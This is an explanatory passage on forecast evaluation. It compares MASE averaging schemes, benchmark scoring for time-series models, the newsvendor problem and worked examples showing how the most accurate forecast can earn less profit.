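Davydenko and Fildes object to the way MASE averages over series. They show that, for forecasts at a fixed horizon, MASE is an arithmetic mean of ratios, where each ratio is a method's MAE on one series divided by the naive forecast's MAE. Suppose a method halves the naive forecast's error on one series and doubles it on another. The ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, which makes the method look 25 percent worse than the naive forecast, while their geometric mean is 1.

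The problem is clearer when each of two methods is used in turn as the benchmark, a case that *Forecast Error Measures* (Davydenko and Fildes, 2016) describes. If method A has MAEs of 1 and 2 on two series and method B has 2 and 1, the arithmetic mean of the MAE ratios is 1.25 whichever method is the benchmark, so each appears 25 percent worse than the other. Geometric means avoid this contradiction because changing the benchmark multiplies every method's score by the same factor, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

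Their alternative, the average relative MAE, is a weighted geometric mean:

$$\text{AvgRelMAE} = \exp\left(\frac{\sum_i n_i \ln r_i}{\sum_i n_i}\right), \qquad r_i = \frac{\text{MAE}_i}{\text{MAE}_i^{\,\text{benchmark}}}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of forecasts for series $i$, and both MAEs come from the test data. A value of 0.9 means that the method's MAE was on average 10 percent below the benchmark's.

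The arithmetic mean can, however, better reflect the change in total error. Suppose the naive forecast is off by 10 units on each of two products, and a method halves one error and doubles the other. The total error rises from 20 units to 25, an increase of 25 percent, which matches the arithmetic mean of 1.25, while the geometric mean of 1 implies no change. If the naive errors are instead 10 and 5 and the method's are 5 and 10, the total stays at 15, which matches the geometric mean. Which average is closer to the change in total error therefore depends on the sizes of the errors behind the ratios, and neither average uses those sizes. The geometric mean is better suited to describing a typical proportional improvement, which is usually the purpose of comparing methods over unrelated series.

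The other objection to MASE is that a small denominator can make it very large. Suppose 19 of 20 products have a MASE of 0.8, and sales of the last one barely changed during a short training period, so its naive MAE is 0.2. A forecast with an MAE of 3 units on that product has a MASE of 15, which raises the average over all 20 products to 1.51. If the training data never changed, the MASE is undefined. A geometric mean reduces the effect of such outliers, but it is zero for any method that forecasts one series perfectly, no matter how badly the method does on the others.

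It is less clear how much the choice of average matters in practice. Davydenko and Fildes tested the measures on 412 products from a maker of household and personal care goods, whose staff had changed 4,779 of the software's monthly forecasts by hand. The changes raised MAPE from 48 to 57 percent, but they lowered MASE from 0.96 to 0.90 and cut the error by 10 percent as measured by the average relative MAE. The two scaled measures differed only for upward adjustments, which left MASE unchanged but improved the average relative MAE, a geometric mean, by 4 percent. On these data, replacing MAPE mattered far more than the choice between the two averages.

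### When forecasting zero wins

MASE is defined for intermittent demand as long as the training data vary, but that doesn't make it a good guide. Suppose a product sells 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5 units over five days.

| Forecast every day | Errors | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 1.0 | 2.24 |
| 1 (the mean) | −1, −1, −1, −1, 4 | 1.6 | 2.00 |

Forecasting zero has the lower MAE, and so the lower MASE, because demand is zero on more than half of the days, which makes the median zero. If the training data were two such weeks in a row, the naive MAE would be 1.67, which gives the zero forecast a MASE of 0.60 and the mean forecast 0.96. A shop that stocked according to the zero forecast would never sell the product, even though that forecast has the better score.

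Current forecasting models show a milder form of the problem. *It's TIME* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that on highly variable series these models tend to produce nearly flat lines, which can still score competitively. In one example, Google's TimesFM 2.5 had a MASE of 0.66 on a series with distinct spikes, even though its forecast missed them. The paper recommends looking at the plotted forecasts as well as the scores. A flat line may be the best available point forecast if nobody can predict when the spikes will come, but it is little help to a user who has to prepare for them.

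Squaring the errors before scaling them removes the reward for zero forecasts. *Evaluating forecast accuracy* defines a mean squared scaled error, and its square root is the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE):

$$\text{RMSSE} = \frac{\text{RMSE}}{\sqrt{R}}, \qquad R = \frac{(y_2-y_1)^2+(y_3-y_2)^2+\dots+(y_T-y_{T-1})^2}{T-1}$$

Here $R$ is the naive forecast's mean squared error on the training data. With the same two weeks of training data, the mean forecast has an RMSSE of 0.69 and the zero forecast has 0.77, so the mean is more accurate by this measure. The M5 competition of 2020, in which entrants forecast daily sales at Walmart, used RMSSE because many products sold nothing on most days. The organizers also weighted each series by its recent sales in dollars, so errors on products with high revenue counted more. This brings the score closer to what a retailer cares about, but the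 weights reflect revenue rather than margin, and the score still treats forecasting a unit too many the same as forecasting a unit too few.

### How current benchmarks use it

MASE is now the usual point-forecast measure for time-series foundation models, which are large models trained in advance on many series so that they can forecast a new one without further training. Comparing these models requires averaging over series that have almost nothing in common. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) groups 144,000 series from seven fields, with frequencies from seconds to years, into 97 forecasting tasks. It originally scored point forecasts by MAPE, but a note in the leaderboard's code (*utils.py*) records a later change to MASE and the geometric mean.

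*$t_0$* (2026) describes the current procedure. The evaluators calculate a seasonal MASE for each series and average within the task. They then divide by the seasonal naive forecast's score on the same task and take the geometric mean of these ratios over the 97 tasks. Suppose a model has a MASE of 3.0 on a task where the seasonal naive forecast has 4.0, and 0.9 on a task where it has 0.8. The ratios are 0.75 and 1.13, so the model did better than the seasonal naive forecast on the first task and worse on the second, even though its raw MASE was higher on the first. The geometric mean of the two ratios is 0.92.

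The second step deals with the misreading of long-horizon scores, since a ratio below 1 does mean that the model beat the seasonal naive forecast on the test data. The third addresses the objection to arithmetic averaging across tasks, but the average within each task is still arithmetic, so one nearly constant series can distort it. Qiao and colleagues use the same procedure for TIME, a benchmark of 98 tasks from 50 datasets chosen because few or no earlier benchmarks had used them. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026) also uses it, across 78 groups of tasks, to test language models that forecast with the help of written context.

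Shchur and colleagues instead report a skill score, which is 1 minus the geometric mean of the ratios, so 0.92 becomes 8 percent. They limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100 so that a single perfect or disastrous task can't decide the average. They also checked that none of their 100 tasks has a denominator close to zero. Amazon's Chronos-2 led with a skill score of 35.5 percent. Some of these researchers also built Chronos-2, but it was among the top three in TIME as well. By September 2026 the comparison had grown to 29 methods, and *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) lists Google's newer TimesFM-3 among the leaders alongside Chronos-2.

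Alongside the skill score, Shchur and colleagues report a win rate, the share of a model's comparisons with other models, across all tasks, in which it has the lower MASE. The two measures can rank models differently. The model FlowState won 70.5 percent of its comparisons and TabPFN-TS won 63.9 percent, but TabPFN-TS had the higher skill score, 29.8 percent against 27.8, because its better results made up for its fewer wins in the average. Someone choosing a single model for many small tasks might reasonably look at either measure.

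MASE scores only the point forecast. For forecasts of several quantiles, Shchur and colleagues divide a quantile score by the same seasonal denominator, and the ranking can change. TFT, a neural network trained separately for each task, is behind the decision-tree method CatBoost on MASE but well ahead of it on the quantile score. Some newer benchmarks don't use MASE. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), which tests forecasts of what follows an intervention, divides a forecast's weighted MAPE by that of a baseline that repeats the last value. Large series dominate the score within each task, but dividing by the baseline keeps large tasks from dominating the overall score.

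The final average in each of these benchmarks depends on what counts as one unit. If the unit is a task, a dataset with three series has as much influence as one with thousands. Shchur and colleagues found that their ranking stayed nearly the same when they gave every field, or every data frequency, equal total weight. But when Qiao and colleagues averaged over individual series instead of tasks, the ranking of the models changed noticeably, and they regard the right level of averaging as an open question.

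## How is a forecast turned into expected profit?

A forecast affects profit only when someone acts on it. To calculate that profit, an analyst must specify the decision, the rule that maps the forecast to the decision, the payoff from each decision under each outcome, and the constraints on what the user can do. For a shop, the decision may be how many units to order, and the rule may be to order exactly the number forecast. The payoff is revenue minus purchase cost, and the constraint may be shelf space. Changing any of these can change the profit from the same forecast.

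### The newsvendor problem

The simplest standard case is the newsvendor problem, in which a seller chooses how much to stock for one selling period before knowing demand. The same problem occurs in manufacturing, services and personal decisions, whenever the amount needed is random and the consequences of having too much and too little are known (Porteus, 2008, *The Newsvendor Problem*).

The best order follows from weighing one more unit. Suppose a shop plans to order $Q$ units. The next unit sells only if demand $D$ is greater than $Q$. If it sells, the shop gains the margin $c_u$, the price minus the purchase cost. If it doesn't sell, the shop loses $c_o$, the purchase cost minus whatever the leftover unit fetches. The extra unit raises expected profit, the probability-weighted average over all outcomes, if

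$$P(D>Q)\,c_u > P(D\le Q)\,c_o$$

The chance of selling the next unit falls as the order grows, so at some point the extra unit no longer pays. The best order is the smallest $Q$ for which

$$P(D\le Q) \ge \frac{c_u}{c_u+c_o}$$

The fraction on the right is the critical ratio, and the best order is the quantile of demand at that probability.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newsvendor Inventory Problem* applies this to a gift shop that buys dated Christmas ornaments at \$55, sells them at \$80 and sells any leftovers at \$40. Each unit short costs \$25 and each unit over costs \$15, which gives a critical ratio of 0.625. Demand is 5, 6, 7 or 8 with probabilities of 20, 25, 30 and 25 percent. The seventh ornament has a 55 percent chance of selling at full price, so it adds 0.55 × 25 − 0.45 × 15, or \$7, to expected profit. The eighth has only a 25 percent chance of selling at full price and would reduce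 expected profit by \$5. The shop should therefore order 7, for an expected profit of \$149, compared with \$142 for 6 and \$144 for 8.

If a product sells for 10, costs 2 and has no resale value, each unit short costs the shop 8 and each unit over costs it 2, so the critical ratio is 0.8. The shop should order enough to meet all demand on 80 percent of days. If the product cost 8, the ratio would be 0.2 and the shop should expect to sell out on most days. The best order can therefore be far from the usual point forecasts. For the product whose daily demand had a mean of 90, a median of 80 and a 0.9 quantile of 150, the best order would be 150 if it cost 1 and sold for 10.

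A shortage may cost the shop more than the lost margin. *Newsvendor Conditional Value-at-Risk Minimisation* (2022) adds a penalty for each unit of unmet demand. If each unit short also cost the shop 2 in lost future business, the critical ratio would rise from 0.80 to 0.83. The paper also covers sellers who want to limit their losses in the worst cases, for whom expected profit is the wrong objective.

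### Equal errors, unequal losses

Suppose the shop orders exactly the forecast quantity of the product that costs 2 and sells for 10, and demand turns out to be 100.

| Forecast and order | Forecast error | Profit | Loss against perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | −10 | 780 | 20 |
| 90 | +10 | 720 | 80 |
| 130 | −30 | 740 | 60 |

The first two forecasts have the same MAE, RMSE, MAPE and MASE, yet the low forecast costs four times as much as the high one. It also costs more than the third forecast, whose error is three times as large.

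The shop can correct a forecast that is always 10 units too low by adding 10, and one that is always 10 units too high by subtracting 10. It then earns 800 with either, so the gap of 60 in profit between them came from the rule of ordering the forecast unchanged. A profit figure therefore describes a forecast together with a decision rule. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) draws a similar distinction for weather warnings, between users who take a forecast at face value because they have no information about its reliability and users who have that information and should change the threshold at which they act.

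The correction works only if the shop knows the bias and the bias lasts. A method that is sometimes 10 too high and sometimes 10 too low, with no pattern, has no consistent bias to correct. Many users don't make the correction, and then the bias is expensive. *Optimising forecasting models for inventory planning* (Kourentzes, Trapero and Barrow, 2019) cites work by Sanders and Graman in which bias affected the resulting decisions much more than accuracy did.

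### Three decision rules

A shop can order the point forecast itself, add a safety stock to it, or choose the order from the whole predictive distribution. The usual safety stock is a multiple of the standard deviation of the forecast errors. With normally distributed errors and a critical ratio of 0.8, the multiple is 0.84, because 80 percent of a normal distribution lies below the point 0.84 standard deviations above its mean.

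Suppose demand has a true mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, and the forecast equals the mean. The safety stock is then 25 units. The table shows expected profit under two demand distributions with this mean and standard deviation. One is normal. In the other, demand is 90 on nine days in ten and 190 on the tenth.

| Rule | Normal demand: order | Expected profit | Demand of 90 or 190: order | Expected profit |
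|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order the forecast | 100 | 680 | 100 | 710 |
| Add safety stock | 125 | 716 | 125 | 685 |
| Use the whole distribution | 125 | 716 | 90 | 720 |

With normal demand, safety stock adds 36 to the daily profit, and knowing the whole distribution adds nothing more. With the other distribution, adding safety stock is less profitable than ordering just the forecast. The 35 units above 90 are left over on nine days in ten, and on the tenth they cover only about a third of the extra demand. The third rule sets the order at 90 units because that is enough on 90 percent of days, more than the required 80 percent. Gneiting calls such a choice the Bayes act, meaning the decision with the lowest expected loss under the predictive distribution.

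The third rule can't do worse than the others if the distribution is right, but a shop has to estimate it and may misjudge how often rare busy days occur. The safety-stock rule needs only a mean and a standard deviation. Trapero, Cardós and Kourentzes write in *Empirical safety stock estimation based on kernel and GARCH models* that most earlier work concentrated on the point forecast and assumed the errors were normal and independent.

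Improving the forecast may also matter more than improving the ordering rule. *A data-driven newsvendor problem* tested ordering methods on sales data from a large German bakery chain, including machine-learning methods that don't assume a particular demand distribution. The machine-learning methods did much better than traditional ones when the data set was large enough, and better forecasting was the largest source of the improvement.

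### What the constraints change

A tight constraint can keep a better forecast from increasing profit. If the shelf holds only 100 units, forecasts of 110 and 130 both lead to an order of 100, and therefore to the same profit.

Constraints also link decisions that would otherwise be separate. In another example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a newsstand sells three journals, buying copies at \$1 each, selling them at \$4 and returning unsold ones for \$0.50. Without a space limit it would order 241 copies, but it has room for only 200. The handout's solution is to give each journal the same chance of selling out, rather than the more intuitive one of cutting every order by the same percentage. The limit lowers expected profit from about \$383 to \$374, and cutting every order by the same percentage would lower it by only another 9 cents.

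The constraints are more complicated for a battery that buys electricity when it is cheap and sells when it is expensive. In Hirsch and Ziel's (2026) *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies*, the battery can't hold more than its capacity, sell energy it hasn't stored, or buy and sell in the same hour. It loses some energy in charging and discharging, and it must be empty at the end of the day. Hirsch and Ziel warn that a forecast that does well for a battery with one hour of storage may do badly for one with two or four. For the one-hour battery, the forecast only has to identify the cheapest and most expensive hours, in the right order, while a larger battery also trades in the next cheapest and next most expensive hours.

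Sometimes the constraint is uncertain. A courier may plan a van's load from forecast parcel sizes and find in the morning that the parcels don't fit. *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection* (2026) handles such cases by using a correction rule, fixed in advance, to turn the plan into one the user can carry out, and then scoring the corrected plan. The courier's rule might be to leave the least urgent parcels behind.

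### Estimating expected profit from past data

Nobody knows the true distribution of demand, so analysts estimate expected profit by simulation. They make forecasts of past demand with a rolling origin, apply the decision rule to each one and average the profits that the orders would have made. Here are four days for the same product, with the shop ordering the forecast:

| Day | Forecast and order | Demand | Profit | Oracle profit | Regret |
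|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 700 | 720 | 20 |
| 2 | 110 | 120 | 880 | 960 | 80 |
| 3 | 110 | 100 | 780 | 800 | 20 |
| 4 | 120 | 130 | 960 | 1,040 | 80 |
| Average | | | 830 | 880 | 50 |

Oracle profit is the profit of someone who knew the outcomes in advance and faced the same constraints. Regret is the oracle profit minus the profit actually made. If $\pi(a,y)$ is the profit from decision $a$ when the outcome is $y$, and $a^*(y)$ is the best decision for that outcome, then

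$$\text{Regret} = \pi(a^*(y),\,y) - \pi(a,\,y)$$

Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023) point out in *Decision-Focused Learning* that minimizing regret is the same as optimizing the result, because the oracle's result doesn't depend on the forecast. Profit and regret therefore always rank methods in the same order on the same test data. Regret has the advantage of showing how far profit falls short of the oracle's. Ordering 10 units more than the forecast on each of the four days would have reduced the average regret from 50 to 20 and raised the average profit to 860, with no change in the forecasts.

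Zero regret is usually impossible, since even someone who knows the exact probabilities doesn't know tomorrow's demand. *Survey of Data-driven Newsvendor* (2024) therefore uses as its benchmark the best order for someone who knows the distribution of demand but not the outcome. In the earlier example with normal demand, an oracle that knows demand in advance earns 800 on average, and ordering the forecast earns 680. Of the 120 difference, 84 is lost because demand is unknown when the order is placed, and 36 is lost by ordering the forecast instead of the best quantity for the distribution.

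The profit from a forecast also has to be compared with what the user would earn without it. *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* (2018) argues that a set of forecasts has economic value only relative to an alternative set. If demand was 110 on the day before the four in the table, a shop that always ordered the previous day's demand would have averaged a profit of 740 a day. The forecast therefore adds 90 a day, or 64 percent of the 140 that a perfect forecast would add.

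Such simulations assume that the analyst can calculate the profit from orders the shop never placed. This is reasonable if the records show demand, but most show sales, and a shop that sold all of its 90 units doesn't know whether customers wanted 90 or 120. Treating sales as demand makes larger orders look less profitable than they would have been. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Black-Box Predict-then-Optimize* (2024) addresses the more general problem of estimating the profit from decisions that weren't made. For example, a website operator knows what it earned from the advertisement it showed, but needs a second model to estimate what another one would have earned, and any error in that model affects the simulated profit.

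The costs may be uncertain too. Kourentzes and colleagues say that the cost of being short is particularly hard to obtain, and suggest setting a target for how often stock should meet all demand instead. In the newsvendor problem, a target of 95 percent of periods implies that being one unit short costs 19 times as much as being one unit over. Researchers sometimes borrow the critical ratio from elsewhere. *Learning When to Restart* (2025) used 0.7 to test methods on emergency-department visits and demand for COVID-19 tests, because a study of hospital staffing had found ratios between 0.67 and 0.76.

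### Granger and Pesaran's case for judging forecasts by decisions

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Forecast Evaluation* (1996), the economists Granger and Pesaran proposed judging forecasts by their average realized value to the decision maker. They developed the argument in *Economic and statistical measures of forecast accuracy* (2000), calling for a closer link between evaluating forecasts and evaluating decisions. They noted that meteorologists had long made that link, but that textbooks on economic forecasting hardly mentioned it.

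Their main example is a problem with two states and two actions. Suppose a fruit grower can protect the trees for 100 a night, and a frost without protection costs 1,000. Frost comes on 10 percent of nights. Forecast A warns of 80 percent of the frosts but also warns on 20 percent of the other nights. Forecast B warns of 50 percent of the frosts and on only 2 percent of the other nights. Over 100 nights, following A's warnings saves the grower 5,400 compared with never protecting the trees, and following B's saves 4,320.

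Granger and Pesaran related such values to the Kuipers score, which meteorologists calculate as the share of events with a warning minus the share of non-events with a warning. The score is 0.60 for A and 0.48 for B, so here it agrees with the money. With $p$ for the frequency of frost, $C$ for the cost of protection, $L$ for the loss, and $H$ and $F$ for the two shares, the saving per night is

$$pH(L-C) - (1-p)FC$$

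If $C/L$ equals $p$, as it does for this grower, the expression reduces to $p(1-p)L(H-F)$, which is the Kuipers score times a constant. For other users, the two can disagree. A grower whose protection costs 400 would lose 2,400 over the 100 nights by following A, and so would do better to ignore it, but would save 2,280 by following B. Both scores are the same as before.

They also applied the approach to the stock market and asked when an investor could profit from predictable returns after transaction costs. A forecast may get the direction right more often than chance and still earn nothing if the typical movement is smaller than the cost of a trade. *On economic evaluation of directional forecasts* (2011) builds on a loss function by Granger, Pesaran and Skouras that accounts for both the size and direction of each movement.

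Many economists agree with the principle. Clements (2005), in *Decision-based Evaluation*, also starts from the idea that people generally make forecasts for a purpose. But *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) finds that forecasters seldom use loss functions based on decisions, perhaps because the losses are hard to quantify or the decision is unknown. For example, a central bank that publishes an inflation forecast doesn't know what every employer, union and lender will do with it.

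A ranking for one decision also may not hold for another. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, compared a machine-learning weather model with a conventional one on several weather-dependent decisions, and the ranking sometimes changed even between decisions that looked alike. A forecaster with many users can avoid choosing among them by publishing probabilities. The grower who pays 100 for protection should act whenever the chance of frost is above 10 percent, and the one who pays 400 whenever it is above 40 percent, so both can use a forecast of 20 percent, though only the first should buy protection.

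## Why can the most accurate forecast earn less?

A forecaster who is unsure about demand has to pick one number from a plausible range. For each accuracy measure, a particular number in that range is expected to score best, and the most profitable order is usually a different number. This gap remains even if the forecaster knows the exact probability of every outcome. It can widen when a trader needs only the differences between hourly prices, when a missed sale costs more on one day than on another, or when a minimum order turns two different forecasts into the same purchase.

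### Which number each measure rewards

Write $Y$ for the uncertain demand and $f$ for the forecast. The expected squared error has two parts:

$$E[(Y-f)^2] = \text{Var}(Y) + (E[Y]-f)^2$$

Expected squared error is the variance of demand plus the squared difference between the forecast and mean demand. The forecaster can't change the variance, so forecasting the mean minimizes the expected squared error by making that difference zero. Taking the square root doesn't change which forecast has the lowest error, so the mean also minimizes RMSE.

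Raising a forecast by one unit reduces the absolute error by one if demand is above the forecast and increases it by one if demand is below. This lowers the expected absolute error as long as demand is more likely to be above the forecast than below it, so the expected error is smallest when the forecast is the median. MASE is a scaled MAE, so the median minimizes it too.

With MAPE, the same one-unit step changes the error by $1/y$ when demand turns out to be $y$. The best forecast is the point where the two sides balance after each outcome's probability has shrunk in proportion to $1/y$:

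$$\int_0^f \frac{p(y)}{y}\,dy = \int_f^\infty \frac{p(y)}{y}\,dy$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability density of demand. The solution is the median of this reweighted distribution. Gneiting proved more generally that if a score is multiplied by a weight that depends only on the outcome, the best forecast is still the same feature (a mean, a median or a quantile), but of the distribution reweighted in the same way. For squared percentage errors the weight is $1/y^2$, so the best forecast is the mean of $1/Y$ divided by the mean of $1/Y^2$. With demand of 50 or 150, this gives 60, the forecast mentioned earlier for the Rossmann competition.

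Newsvendor profit treats forecast errors as absolute error does, except that a unit too low and a unit too high have different weights. The earlier product costs 2 and sells for 10, so each unit short misses a profit of 8 and each unsold unit loses 2. Expected profit is therefore highest at the 0.8 quantile of demand, which is the quantile at the critical ratio. An accuracy measure also favors this quantile if it counts 0.8 for each unit the forecast is too low and 0.2 for each unit it is too high. Forecasters call this measure the quantile loss or pinball loss. For this product, the profit lost against perfect foresight is exactly ten times the quantile loss.

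### Four forecasts from one distribution

The differences are easiest to see when the demand distribution is known. Suppose daily demand is lognormal (its logarithm is normally distributed), with a median of 100 units and a log standard deviation of 0.5. Demand then falls between 61 and 165 units on about two thirds of days and goes far higher on a few. The shop orders exactly what it forecasts.

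| Forecast and order | What it is | MAPE | MAE | RMSE | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77.9 | Reweighted median | **38.3%** | 47.5 | 70.0 | 563 |
| 100 | Median | 43.4% | **43.4** | 61.8 | 650 |
| 113.3 | Mean | 50.5% | 44.7 | **60.4** | 683 |
| 152.3 | 0.8 quantile | 81.6% | 61.1 | 71.9 | **718** |

Each of the four forecasts is best in one column. The most profitable forecast is the worst on all three accuracy measures, and the one with the lowest MAPE earns 22 percent less. All four come from the same correct distribution, so none reflects better knowledge of demand.

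Higher forecasts earn more here only because the margin is large. If the product cost 7 instead of 2, ordering 77.9 would earn 173 a day, ordering 100 would earn 150, and ordering 152.3 would lose 44. The three accuracy columns would stay the same, since none of them includes the cost.

Kolassa (2020) made this argument in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, a commentary on the M4 forecasting competition. A predictive distribution describes what the forecaster believes, and the best one-number summary of it depends on the error measure. Rostami-Tabar (2026) illustrates this in *What Is the Best Point Forecast?* with another lognormal series whose true distribution is known. The best forecasts for that series are about 4.5 for squared error, 2.5 for absolute error and 1 for MAPE. The resulting advice is to start with the decision, work out which feature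 of the distribution it depends on, and only then choose the measure and the model.

Few companies do this in practice, and many don't realize that the choice is already built into their software. A model trained to minimize squared errors forecasts the mean, and one trained to minimize absolute errors forecasts the median. Rostami-Tabar points out that people often train a model on one measure and then judge it on another. For the demand in the table, the two models would forecast 113.3 (the mean) and 100 (the median), even if both were based on the same demand distribution. A company that compared them on MAE would choose the second and earn 33 less per day.

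### When the better-informed forecaster loses

A skilled forecaster can also score worse than one with no skill. In Gneiting's simulation of asset prices, the constant forecast of 0.05 had a lower MAPE than the forecaster who knew how the price is generated, and a slightly lower MAE (0.96 against 0.97). When that forecaster gave the best number for each measure instead of the mean, their MAE fell to 0.86, well below the constant forecast's. Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for a point forecast should either announce the error measure in advance or specify which feature of the distribution they want, such as the mean or the 0.8 quantile.

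Ranking by profit can also put a method that uses more information below one that uses less. In the example of the shop with lognormal demand, a new method that recognizes some busy and quiet days in advance reduces the unexplained log standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.458. It forecasts each day's median, and its MAE is 40.0, a third lower than the 61.1 from ordering 152.3 every day. But ordering the medians earns only 673 a day, while the constant order earns 718. Ordering the new method's 0.8 quantile for each day would earn 736, so judging the method by the profit from its medians would lead the shop to throw away useful information.

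### Forecasts that don't add up

The choice of error measure also matters when a company adds up its forecasts. Kolassa's later commentary, *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022), considers two products with the same skewed demand, averaging 2 units each. For each product, the best forecast is 2 for squared error, 1.68 for MAE and 0.69 for MAPE. Total demand averages 4, but the two MAPE forecasts add up to only 1.39. Forecasting the total directly to minimize MAPE would give 2.67 if the two demands were uncorrelated. Both figures come from minimizing MAPE correctly, 1.39 for each product separately and 2.67 for the total.

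A buyer planning purchases for the whole company can add the mean demands for all the products to get the mean of total demand, but medians and profit-maximizing orders generally don't add up this way. According to the commentary, the 0.95 quantile of total demand at several sites is almost always smaller than the sum of the sites' 0.95 quantiles, because the sites rarely all have a busy day at once. A central warehouse serving all the sites would therefore need less stock than they need separately. A company may need means to set its budget and quantiles to set its stock levels, and a single set of point forecasts can't serve both purposes well.

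### Decisions that use only part of a forecast

Many of the errors that an accuracy measure counts may not affect the decision, even when it is clear which number to report. For example, the operator of a lossless battery can buy one megawatt-hour in one hour and sell it in a later one. The actual prices over four hours are 40, 44, 60 and 64.

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | MAE | Trade | Profit |
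|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual price | 40 | 44 | 60 | 64 | | | |
| Forecast A | 55 | 59 | 75 | 79 | 15 | Buy in 1, sell in 4 | 24 |
| Forecast B | 44 | 41 | 64 | 61 | 3.5 | Buy in 2, sell in 3 | 16 |

Forecast B's MAE is less than a quarter of Forecast A's, and its RMSE, MAPE and MASE are also lower. Forecast A is too high by 15 in every hour, but it correctly identifies the cheapest and most expensive hours, and the battery's schedule depends only on those. Forecast B's errors are small, but they change sign from hour to hour, which reverses the price order of the first two hours and of the last two.

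The profit from a trade depends on the difference between two prices, so what matters is the error in the selling hour minus the error in the buying hour. Equal errors cancel. Even a forecast of 0, 1, 1 and 2, with an MAE of 51, would lead to the best trade. This helps explain why RMSE and MAE were only weakly correlated with battery revenue in the work by Maciejowska and colleagues mentioned earlier.

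The level of prices matters once the battery loses energy. If it returns only 80 percent of what it buys, the best trade earns 0.8 × 64 − 40, or 11.2. A forecast that is too high by the same amount in every hour still leads to this trade if that amount is below 56. Above 56, the lost energy is expected to cost more than the price difference earns, so the battery stays idle.

Other users of the same forecasts need an accurate price level. For example, suppose a factory earns 50 minus the price of power in each hour it runs, so it runs only when it expects a price below 50. With Forecast B, it runs in the first two hours and earns 10 + 6 = 16. With Forecast A, it expects prices above 50 all day, so it stays closed and earns nothing. The factory and the battery's owner should therefore buy different forecasts.

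A budget depends on a total, so errors with opposite signs cancel. If a company forecasts 10 too much for one customer and 10 too little for another, its total is exactly right. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, measured how much this matters at their employer, Field Nation, a marketplace for technicians who do on-site repairs. The company plans around the total value of work completed each month. Its own forecasting method takes the value from the same month of the previous year and adjusts it for recent momentum.

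This simple method came second of 19 at forecasting the total, and no other method was significantly better. When Islam and Mohammed scored forecasts for each of 1,887 customers, it came 23rd of 25, and 19 methods were significantly better. A company that planned around the total but chose its method by average accuracy per customer would have rejected a method that forecast the total very well. Choosing by accuracy on the total would be just as bad for a manager who allocates staff to individual customers.

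Islam and Mohammed checked whether this happened only because large customers dominated the total. Weighting each customer by its average monthly volume moved the company's method from 23rd to 20th, so most of the change came from errors canceling in the sum. A method of the same type showed the same reversal on the Walmart data from the M5 competition. It ranked first of seven on total sales and last on individual products in individual stores.

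Safety stock is another quantity that the point forecast doesn't determine, because it depends on how widely the errors spread. Islam and Mohammed used each method's past errors to build prediction intervals around its forecasts, then scored the intervals with a measure that penalizes width and outcomes that fall outside. The method with the most accurate point forecasts ranked only 11th on intervals. Across all 25 methods, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.39, and for customers with intermittent demand it was 0.02. On the M5 data, however, the correlation was 0.89, and they couldn't establish why the two datasets differed. A shop that needs safety stock should therefore check the intervals directly, though the same method may win.

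### Errors that cost more than others

MAE and RMSE weight errors of the same size equally, whenever they occur, but margins change over time. For example, a florist sells about 50 bouquets on an ordinary day at a margin of 2 each, and 300 on Valentine's Day at a margin of 10 each. Two methods both forecast slightly too few sales on each of ten days, so every bouquet they miss is a lost sale.

| | Missed per ordinary day (9 days) | Missed on Valentine's Day | MAE | RMSE | Lost margin |
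|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 2 | 6 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 96 |
| Method B | 4 | 1 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 82 |

Method A is more accurate on both measures but loses 14 more. Its lead comes from ordinary days, when a missed bouquet costs little. The mismatch is worse with MAPE, because a bouquet missed on Valentine's Day counts for a sixth as much as one missed on an ordinary day, although it costs the florist five times as much. MASE doesn't help either, because it divides every error in the series by the same number, the naive forecast's error.

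The same problem affects averages over products. In *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021) ranked the competition's entries by several measures, with and without weighting each series by its recent dollar sales. Rankings by MAE and by dollar-weighted MAE had a correlation of only 0.26. Rankings by symmetric MAPE and by dollar-weighted MAE were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01.

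Some of this disagreement is noise. Hewamalage and colleagues split the products into two random halves and ranked the top 50 entries on each by dollar-weighted MAE. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.66. The correlation between the two measures was far lower, at 0.26, so the weights must have changed the order considerably. Weights based on margins instead of dollar sales could produce another ranking.

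### Different forecasts, same order

Minimum orders and pack sizes can make different forecasts lead to the same decision, as limited shelf space did earlier. If the supplier in the lognormal example required an order of at least 120 units, the forecasts of 77.9, 100 and 113.3 would all lead to an order of 120 and a profit of 695, even though they differ in accuracy.

Such limits can also reverse a ranking, because a small error near a threshold can do more harm than a large one elsewhere. Suppose the supplier sells only full pallets of 100 units, the shop rounds its forecast up, and demand turns out to be 195. One method forecasts 202, which is 7 too high, so the shop buys three pallets. Another forecasts 150, which is 45 too low, so the shop buys two. If each unit costs 2 and sells for 10, the shop earns 1,350 with the first forecast and 1,550 with the second. The second forecast was lucky,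 and over many days a better forecast will usually lead to the right number of pallets more often. In a short test, though, a few such days can decide which method earns more.

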